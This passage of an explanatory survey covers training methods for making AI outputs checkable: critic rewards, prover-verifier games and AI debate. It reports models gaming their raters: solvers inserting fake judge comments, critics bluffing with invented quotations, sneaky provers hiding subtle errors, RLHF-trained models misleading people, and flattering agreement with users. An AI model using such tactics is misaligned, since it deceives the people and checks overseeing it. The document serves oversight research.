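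### Rewarding a critic for bringing a judge to the truth

In the DeepMind experiment, the rater could check the work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) mainly studied debates in which a critic wins when the judge rejects a solution, but they also trained two critics with ground-truth labels. For both critics, a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the maths solutions, so the critic could influence only what was said about them.

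One critic judged the solution itself and was rewarded when its verdict on whether the solution was correct matched the ground truth. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. The other critic was rewarded when a frozen judge model reached the correct verdict after reading its critique. Its reward rose only slowly.

The second critic's reward is almost a full discrimination reward. The answer is fixed, the rater sees the working, and the critic earns the same reward whether the rater correctly accepts the answer or correctly rejects it. The main difference from a model explaining its own answer is that someone else wrote the solution, so the critic has no mistake of its own to reveal.

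Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely, or been too noisy to give a clear signal. Either would slow learning. If the judge gives the same verdict whichever critique it reads, every critique earns the same reward, so training can't favour better ones. Noise hides differences between critiques. In the paper's main experiments, the reward was the average of eight votes by the judge. If a judge is equally likely to vote either way, that average has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a critique that makes the correct verdict 10 points more likely would be hard to pick out.

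The judge's stubbornness can't fully explain the result, though. In early debates without a word limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, so the judge could evidently be persuaded, at least to reject solutions. Kenton and colleagues think it is considerably harder to learn to lead a judge to the truth about a flawed solution than to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. They also warn that the rewards in these experiments aren't directly comparable, so the difference in speed is only suggestive.

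Comparing the two critics still shows that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The main obstacle was therefore probably getting another model to act on the critic's assessments, rather than detecting errors. Elasky and colleagues found something similar without training, when one of their judges misread the code and so dismissed a correct objection.

The experiment doesn't rule out gaming of the discrimination reward. Kenton and colleagues reported only how the rewards changed during training and did no detailed qualitative analysis of these critics. A critic that invented a fault in a wrong solution, or just wrote "this is correct" in bold, could have earned its reward as easily as one that found the real error. Slow progress also leaves less time for gaming to appear. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment with a persuasion reward, accuracy rose for a long time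 before it collapsed.

Even a reward for classification alone can be gamed if the labels are unbalanced. *StepWiser* (2025) trained a judge to analyze each step of a solution in writing and then give a verdict, which earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label. About 70% of the steps in one training set were correct. In early runs, the judge could score well by predicting "correct" most of the time, and its performance deteriorated. The researchers fixed this by discarding some of the correct steps so that correct and incorrect steps were equally common.

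### Helping a model predict human ratings

In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to write explanations for another that predicts human ratings. The rated items included news summaries, conversations with an AI assistant and books. The explainer first learned to imitate a larger model's explanations. The rating model then read the explainer's own explanations, and the explainer earned more reward when the rating model gave a higher probability to the rating a person had chosen.

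This reward has nearly the same form as a discrimination reward based on the logarithmic score, but it replaces the truth with a person's opinion. If people tend to overrate fluent summaries, the explainer gets a higher reward by helping the rating model overrate them too.

The extra training improved the predictions. Their rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, rose from 0.46 to 0.48 for summaries, from 0.66 to 0.71 for conversations and from 0.25 to 0.35 for books.

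It's less clear that the explanations improved. Another model checked whether each one gave relevant and specific evidence. It passed 98.2% of the explanations for summaries, up from 97.7% before the extra training, and the pass rates on the other two tasks also changed by less than one percentage point. The explanations for summaries included a short text and a score for each criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, so the explainer could have helped the rater by adjusting the scores while leaving the reasons much the same. The experiment doesn't show whether better scores or better reasons helped, and the check was too lenient to show this either. For books, it passed 84.6% of explanations even after the researchers had replaced parts of them with generic text.

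### Helping a simulator predict the model

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's reasoning for revealing why the model gave its answer. In their main test, they added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. A simulator read the model's reasoning and answer, then predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. They rewarded the reasoning if the prediction was correct.

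The model can give a wrong answer and still earn the full reward, as long as its reasoning makes its behaviour predictable. The method also trains the model's chain of thought, which isn't always the same as an explanation written for a reader.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and agreed with the user. The answer is the same, but a reader can now see that it is flattery.

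The model did not game this reward by admitting to the influence of every cue, which would have been equivalent to blanket hedging. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. This is the clearest case of a model learning to make selective admissions from a simulated reader.

Most of that success came from training the model on rewritten reasoning. Hase and Potts had the model rewrite its unhelpful reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, then trained it on the rewrites that led the simulator to the correct prediction. When they used reinforcement learning without rewriting, progress was more than five times slower, and the gains carried over less well to new kinds of cue. The average reasoning also grew from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged. Showing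 a model how to admit a cue's influence may therefore be safer than rewarding any reasoning that leads the simulator to the correct prediction.

Another warning sign was that the method barely helped with cues that argued against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For these cues, the combined score for catches and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option.

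The other appeared when the researchers replaced cues with more varied changes to the question. On two of four datasets, the simulator's predictions improved even when it couldn't see the reasoning, because the model had changed its answers in ways that made them easier to predict. Hase and Potts describe this as greater consistency, and accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. But a discrimination reward could similarly lead a model to choose answers that are easier to judge.

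An explanation can also help one reader and mislead another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators of different strengths to test models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict behaviour but made strong simulators' predictions worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these claims were often wrong. A developer who tested only with a weak simulator would have thought the training had worked.

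### Which forms of gaming could these experiments have caught?

The designs differ in ways that determine which strategies were open to the model and which the researchers could have noticed.

| Experiment | Who chooses the answer | Rater in training | Does the rater adapt? | Gaming the results could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | The trained model | A model that judges only tone | No | Blanket hedging, worse answers |
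| Band and colleagues | The trained model | A small stand-in for a reader | No | Uniform confidence, lower accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic that convinces | Another model | A model that sees the solution | No | Very little, from reward alone |
| Ghari and colleagues | Fixed in the dataset | A model trained on human ratings | Yes, retrained on the new explanations | Generic explanations |
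| Hase and Potts | The trained model | A model that predicts behaviour | No | Blanket confession, changed answers |

Strategic flagging is missing from the last column because none of these experiments tested for it. People still accepted 17 wrong answers from the LACIE-trained model. The model may have failed to detect those errors, or it may have detected them and sounded sure anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the doubts it expressed with a separate measure of whether it detected the errors, such as its internal confidence.

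LACIE's good results on sandbagging also come from a test that gave the model little chance to learn it. The model learned from a fixed set of responses for at most 250 steps and never tried new ones on the listener during training. If it had tried new responses, and if "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, it could have earned the highest reward by declining every question in a way the listener rejected. Although the training data contained no abstentions to reinforce, the abstention rate rose to between 25% and 35% in the three base models.

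In four of the five designs, the rater also stayed the same throughout training, so it couldn't learn to stop relying on a signal that the model overused. Retraining the rater on the model's latest output might solve this, if the rater learns to recognise errors and not just the model's new signals.

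## Training a solver against a checker

A *prover-verifier game* trains the rater along with the model. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. A powerful model, the prover, sends a message about the question to a weaker model, the verifier, which answers yes or no. The verifier earns more reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns more when the verifier is more likely to say yes, even when the correct answer is no.

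The prover therefore has a persuasion reward. Both models are rewarded for the same verdict when the right answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover tries to fool the verifier, and the verifier learns from the attempts. The aim is a way of checking messages that is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier of a true yes, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. In the picture example, the prover could send the coordinates of the plus sign and the verifier could look there.

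### Who commits first

Whether the game reliably produces such a system depends on which side chooses its strategy first and whether the verifier knows the question by then. Anil and colleagues compared the eight possible orders by their equilibria, the outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

| Order of play | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the question, and the prover responds (two orders) | Always a complete and sound system |
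| Both commit at once, then see the question | Either such a system or a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the question | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the question before committing (four orders) | The verifier can ignore the prover |

The last row describes a mathematical quirk. A strategy chosen for a single question only has to work on that question, so "always say yes" is perfect if the answer is yes. When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones, and as long as the messages are useless, the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

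If the prover commits first, it does best to say nothing useful. Its reward is the log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages are uninformative, a sensible verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's reward is the log of 0.5, about −0.7. If the messages are fully informative, the reward is 0 when the right answer is yes but negative infinity when it is no. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result applies again here, because the log is concave and a sender with a concave reward should disclose nothing.

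A verifier that commits first can adopt a strict rule, such as answering yes only if there is a blue plus sign at the coordinates it receives. The prover then gains nothing by being vague. This works only if the verifier can follow some complete and sound rule, which the theorem assumes.

A discrimination reward wouldn't make the prover withhold information, because its reward curve bends the other way. But a control experiment showed another weakness. Anil and colleagues trained some pairs in which the prover had the same reward as the verifier, so both got more reward when the verifier gave a high probability to the correct answer. This is a discrimination reward with a rater that learns alongside the model, although these were tiny networks that exchanged tokens instead of explanations. In one task, the prover saw a 0 or a 1 and sent one of 16 tokens. Two of the tokens, "0" and "1", proved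 what the input was, because the prover could send each only when it matched the input. It could send the other 14 with either input.

The researchers then froze each verifier and trained the prover to make it accept every claim. The verifier from the prover-verifier game rejected every false claim, while the verifier from the cooperative pair rejected none. The results were almost identical in a second task with pictures of plus signs. The cooperative pairs had presumably developed a private code, much like the "sure" and "unsure" labels that a model can use in place of an explanation, and such a code works only while the prover is trained to help the verifier answer correctly.

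The verifier's accuracy during training wouldn't have revealed the problem. Anil and colleagues warn that high accuracy may only mean the verifier has learned to recognise a "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. Freezing the rater and training a new model to fool it would be a useful test for any system trained on a discrimination reward.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

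Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained one large model to play two roles, depending on the prompt. In both roles it had to write solutions that the verifier would score highly, but the *helpful* prover's solutions had to be correct and the *sneaky* prover's had to be wrong. In the main experiment, the verifier was from the same GPT-4 family as the prover but was trained with about a thousandth of the compute.

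Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover on a separate set of problems, in both roles, using the verifier's scores.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's examples, including the sneaky ones that had fooled it. Both models then went back to their original weights for the next round.

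The prover's reward depended on whether a solution scored above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. In the table, v is how far the solution's score is above that average.

| Role and answer | Score above average by v | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | v | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −v | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | v | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −v | −1 |

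The helpful prover loses a point when its wrong answer gets a low score, so this isn't a discrimination reward. The game is meant to improve verdicts by training the verifier to catch errors and the helpful prover to make right answers convincing, but it never rewards the helpful prover for exposing its own errors.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. One early solution to a problem about a lemonade stall speculated about why the owner was selling lemonade. A late solution to a problem about paint made only one error. It calculated 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

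Later verifiers were also harder for separately trained attackers to fool. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for as long as the researchers kept trying. Those with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to two of the three until round 4.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether people benefited too. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so accuracy works like balanced accuracy. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, which had learned from human-written maths. The researchers published these results only as graphs, without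 exact percentages.

So the game kept solutions as easy to judge as they were at the start while the model got better at maths. Half of the solutions in the test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test is relevant to error detection. But the graphs average over right and wrong solutions, so the improvement between rounds could have come mostly from people accepting more right answers, as it did for the model raters when Zhu and colleagues measured ordinary post-training.

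The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is much weaker. In a pilot, ten people had a minute per solution, and their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have improved accuracy in the later rounds, but fatigue could explain the fall.

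### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model on correctness alone. The model wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when its answer was right. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

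The helpful prover stayed readable but solved fewer problems than a model trained on correctness alone. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement that correctness training did. Kim and Lee, who later tried to fix the problem, put the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training, a 20-point difference known as the *legibility tax*. Combined with OpenAI's claim, these figures would mean that the starting model solved about 40%.

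Some of this tax may come from how Kirchner and colleagues set up the training. Both roles used the same weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky role taught the model to give wrong answers. The reward also gave the helpful prover a reason to avoid some right answers. It lost a full point for a right solution with a below-average score, but almost nothing for a wrong solution that scored just above average. The researchers deliberately put convincingness first because a reward that always favoured right answers led to worse training.

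The verifier's size mattered too. The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover wrote long filler about "useful notations" and "useful concepts". With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became good at maths but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

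### What the sneaky role catches

The sneaky prover makes superficial signals, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout, risky for the verifier to rely on. If such a signal raised the verifier's score for a solution, the sneaky prover would learn to use it in wrong solutions. The next verifier would then be trained on labelled examples in which the signal is weak evidence of correctness. Correct working is harder to imitate, because a wrong solution must contain an error somewhere.

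Blanket hedging and sandbagging don't normally raise the helpful prover's reward in this game either, though the sneaky role has little to do with that. The helpful prover gets a higher reward when the verifier rates a right answer as more convincing, so expressing doubt about everything gains it nothing. It also loses a point each time it deliberately gives a plainly wrong answer, whereas such answers can earn full marks under a discrimination reward that gives no credit for being right.

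But the reward also tends to favour leaving doubts out of the helpful prover's solutions, which is a form of strategic flagging. If the prover points out a weak step, the verifier will probably give the solution a lower score, which reduces the reward for a right answer. If the answer is wrong, the lower score may fall below average, and the penalty is then a full point, more than for a moderately convincing error. When doubts are left out, the verifier has to find the errors without help.

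The sneaky role can also give the verifier a shortcut. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so if the two have different styles, the verifier can score well by recognising the style. It would then probably also give high scores to the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues checked for this shortcut by training a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. Its AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the alternative reward that always favoured right answers, the two roles remained easy to tell apart, which may be why that version worked less well.

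Retraining the verifier may not be enough to make solutions clearer to people. In another version, the prover had no roles and its only reward was the verifier's score. The prover generally took longer in later rounds to find ways to exploit the verifier. But in the flawed pilot, people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones.

The game also needs problems with known answers, because every solution the verifier learns from must be labeled right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The labels cover only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on problems with known answers will stay legible on other problems, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

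Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* later generalised the game to a verifier that can interact with several provers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes another version, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the trained model about each answer. That verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover, which is a much stronger guarantee than a learned verifier offers. But that guarantee is available only for tasks where someone can write down how to check an answer.

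### Fixing the answer before explaining it

If the tax comes from asking one model both to solve a problem and to be easy to check, giving those tasks to separate models should remove it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, published in February 2026. They first trained a solver on correctness alone. A faithful translator then rewrote the solver's working as a clear solution with the same answer, while a sneaky translator wrote an argument for a wrong answer. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

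Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier commits first, in every equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of the translator's right solutions and rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. They also prove that any outcome with these properties is an equilibrium. However, the proof assumes that some verifier can classify every solution correctly. A verifier that could solve all of the problems itself would meet that condition without reading the explanations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the translator must write clearly, and any pressure to do so must come from using a weak verifier.

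On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. That comparison probably exaggerates the tax, because their helpful prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they say could be another main cause of the low score. Their version also differed from the original in its models, prompts and training method.

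The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, as its reward required, so it could hardly lose much accuracy. It is much less clear whether its solutions became easier to judge, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and give an example that asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution works out 42 and 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader can tell which is right only by working out the missing step. One example doesn't show that this is common, but omissions were also the errors that people most often missed in Park and colleagues' experiment.

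Another reason for doubt is that the reward gives the translator no incentive to make the solver's mistakes obvious. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier's scores are standardised within that group. A version that scores at or below average gets −2. A version that scores above average gets its standardised score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong. With only four versions, a standardised score can't be higher than about 1.7, so an above-average version of a wrong answer always gets more than a below-average one.

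Kim and Lee showed that a translator model can rewrite solutions for a verifier without losing accuracy. They didn't try a discrimination reward, but one could use the same split between solving and translating, with the translator getting a higher reward when the verifier rejects a wrong answer.

### When approval is the reward

In a contrasting 2024 study, Wen and colleagues used a reward that imitated human approval, and they didn't train the reward model on the answers that fooled it. The models they studied were small and are now several generations old. For questions about stories, they trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They used one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the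 two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The table shows the results before and after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Human error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
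|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. People made more mistakes even though they were no less careful. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests. But the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while the trained model's could pass every test people wrote and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. On the story questions, the trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

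In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined this experiment's code and found serious problems. The story passages were cut so short during training that, according to GPT-4o, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to be right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

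Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition wouldn't count a model that becomes more persuasive while accuracy stays at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. The new experiment also involved no people and covered only one of the three settings.

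Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the flawed reward models were part of the design. That is a reasonable way to study raters who can't check an answer, but the original paper presented the setup as standard training and didn't mention the shortened stories. The results are still evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not good evidence of how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

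*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a reward for user satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid committing to a claim), and more often misled with statements that were literally true. A model can therefore learn to be evasive even when it is rewarded for pleasing people.

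## Training debaters against a fixed judge

Debate is meant for questions without known answers. It keeps the judge fixed throughout training, while a second model learns to point out what the judge would otherwise miss. A prover-verifier game instead protects the verifier by retraining it on labelled solutions, so it works only where someone already knows the answers.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each copy for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

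In one of their examples, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a fact that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't have to compare all the merits of the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

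The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. When one model presents a solution to a judge with limited computing time, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes finding the best move in many board games. In a small test, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit recognised it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them.

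Debate should discourage blanket hedging, because a debater who doubts everything loses to one who gives a definite answer and can defend it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the question can't be settled. Debate should also discourage staying silent about an error, because the opponent gains by revealing it. Both incentives depend on an opponent who can find the weakness and a judge who can recognise it.

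They also foresaw a reason for debaters to bluff. A Go player who is behind will often start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who expects to lose has the same reason to try a misleading argument with a small chance of working.

Most training experiments use a simpler game, in which a *solver* gives an answer with its working and a critic attacks it. These are the rewards, next to the discrimination reward:

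| Answer | Verdict | Solver | Critic | Discrimination reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Reject | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accept | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solver earns a persuasion reward, and the critic earns the opposite. The discrimination reward equals the solver's reward when the answer is right and the critic's when it is wrong.

The simpler game lacks a safeguard of the original, which lets both debaters defend the same answer so that neither has to lie. In the simpler game, a critic who faces a right answer can win only by misleading the judge.

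### Errors that nobody can find

The best-known objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can hide an error where even an honest expert can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in 2020 when they had people debate physics questions, and described it in *Debate update*. They illustrate it with a very large number that a standard test shows isn't prime, but whose factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these two claims is false, but would have to find the factors to say which.

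The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong but it's hard to say which. The judge sees two long arguments in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But they could construct such *obfuscated arguments* for all of their physics questions, and on those questions they found no reliable way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

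They also found that rewarding wins encourages overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% in the 98% of cases where the claim is true. To address this, they scored the stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule. On the logarithmic score, the honest debater averages −0.10 and the overconfident one −0.18.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), offers a partial answer to obfuscated arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to state how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't show that any of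 those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this using about as much computation as Alice.

The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn its conclusion. The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions. A revised version from July 2026 corrects the definition of a stable argument, because the original main theorem contained an error.

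*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that works for each individual question. In its example, Alice claims that most papers in a field support some assumption. If she says that two-thirds of them do and the true figure is below half, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

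Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 for the first of these arguments and 50 for the second. If Alice breaks her claims down d times in succession, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim had 99 parts, an exhaustive search would take nearly a million checks. Bob doesn't need to know where the error is. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only for verdicts on particular claims.

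These results don't help much with the explanations most experiments study. A maths solution is often a chain of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. The sensitivity of such a chain equals its number of steps, so Bob does no better than someone who checks steps at random.

### Early evidence from trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear benefit from training models to win debates. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each of two rounds, so neither had the last word.

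As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent didn't improve its accuracy in this way. But direct rebuttal may not have mattered much, because most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy disappeared when Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer. They also assigned the answers that debaters argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to answer better.

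### Training with and without a critic

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, let the solver choose its answers. They trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

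The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers in this debate only for measurement. They compared the debate with training the solver on the judge's votes alone, which rewards only persuasion, and with training it on the true answers.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also got worse, as measured by the Matthews coefficient. The solver had learned to insert comments into its solutions that read as if the judge or an opponent had written them. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

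With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't start impersonating the judge.

The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy falls soon after the peak is risky to use. However, some of the delay in that fall may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will also take longer to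 learn how to fool the judge.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so this format did not replace a critic, at least in this setting.

### What the critics learned

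The critics in this experiment were useful but not honest. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, even when their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Many of their objections pointed out steps the solver really had skipped. Others were nitpicks about the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers should be real or complex. These nitpicks occasionally won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

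Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped the critics from winning by sheer length, as they had in early runs. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language, though the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

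Critics bluffed much more often when the judge was weakened so that it could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. They made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. The judge often accepted their claims, but its verdicts were still more reliable with a critic than without one.

Letting the solver reply to the critic raised its accuracy further, nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. With the stronger judge, replies didn't help. The solver's replies weren't especially clear either, since they also used capitals and made accusations against the critic.

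Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers. At first the solvers followed the instruction, and one wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, they stopped following it and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a habit learned in training.

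### Better answers and worse verdicts

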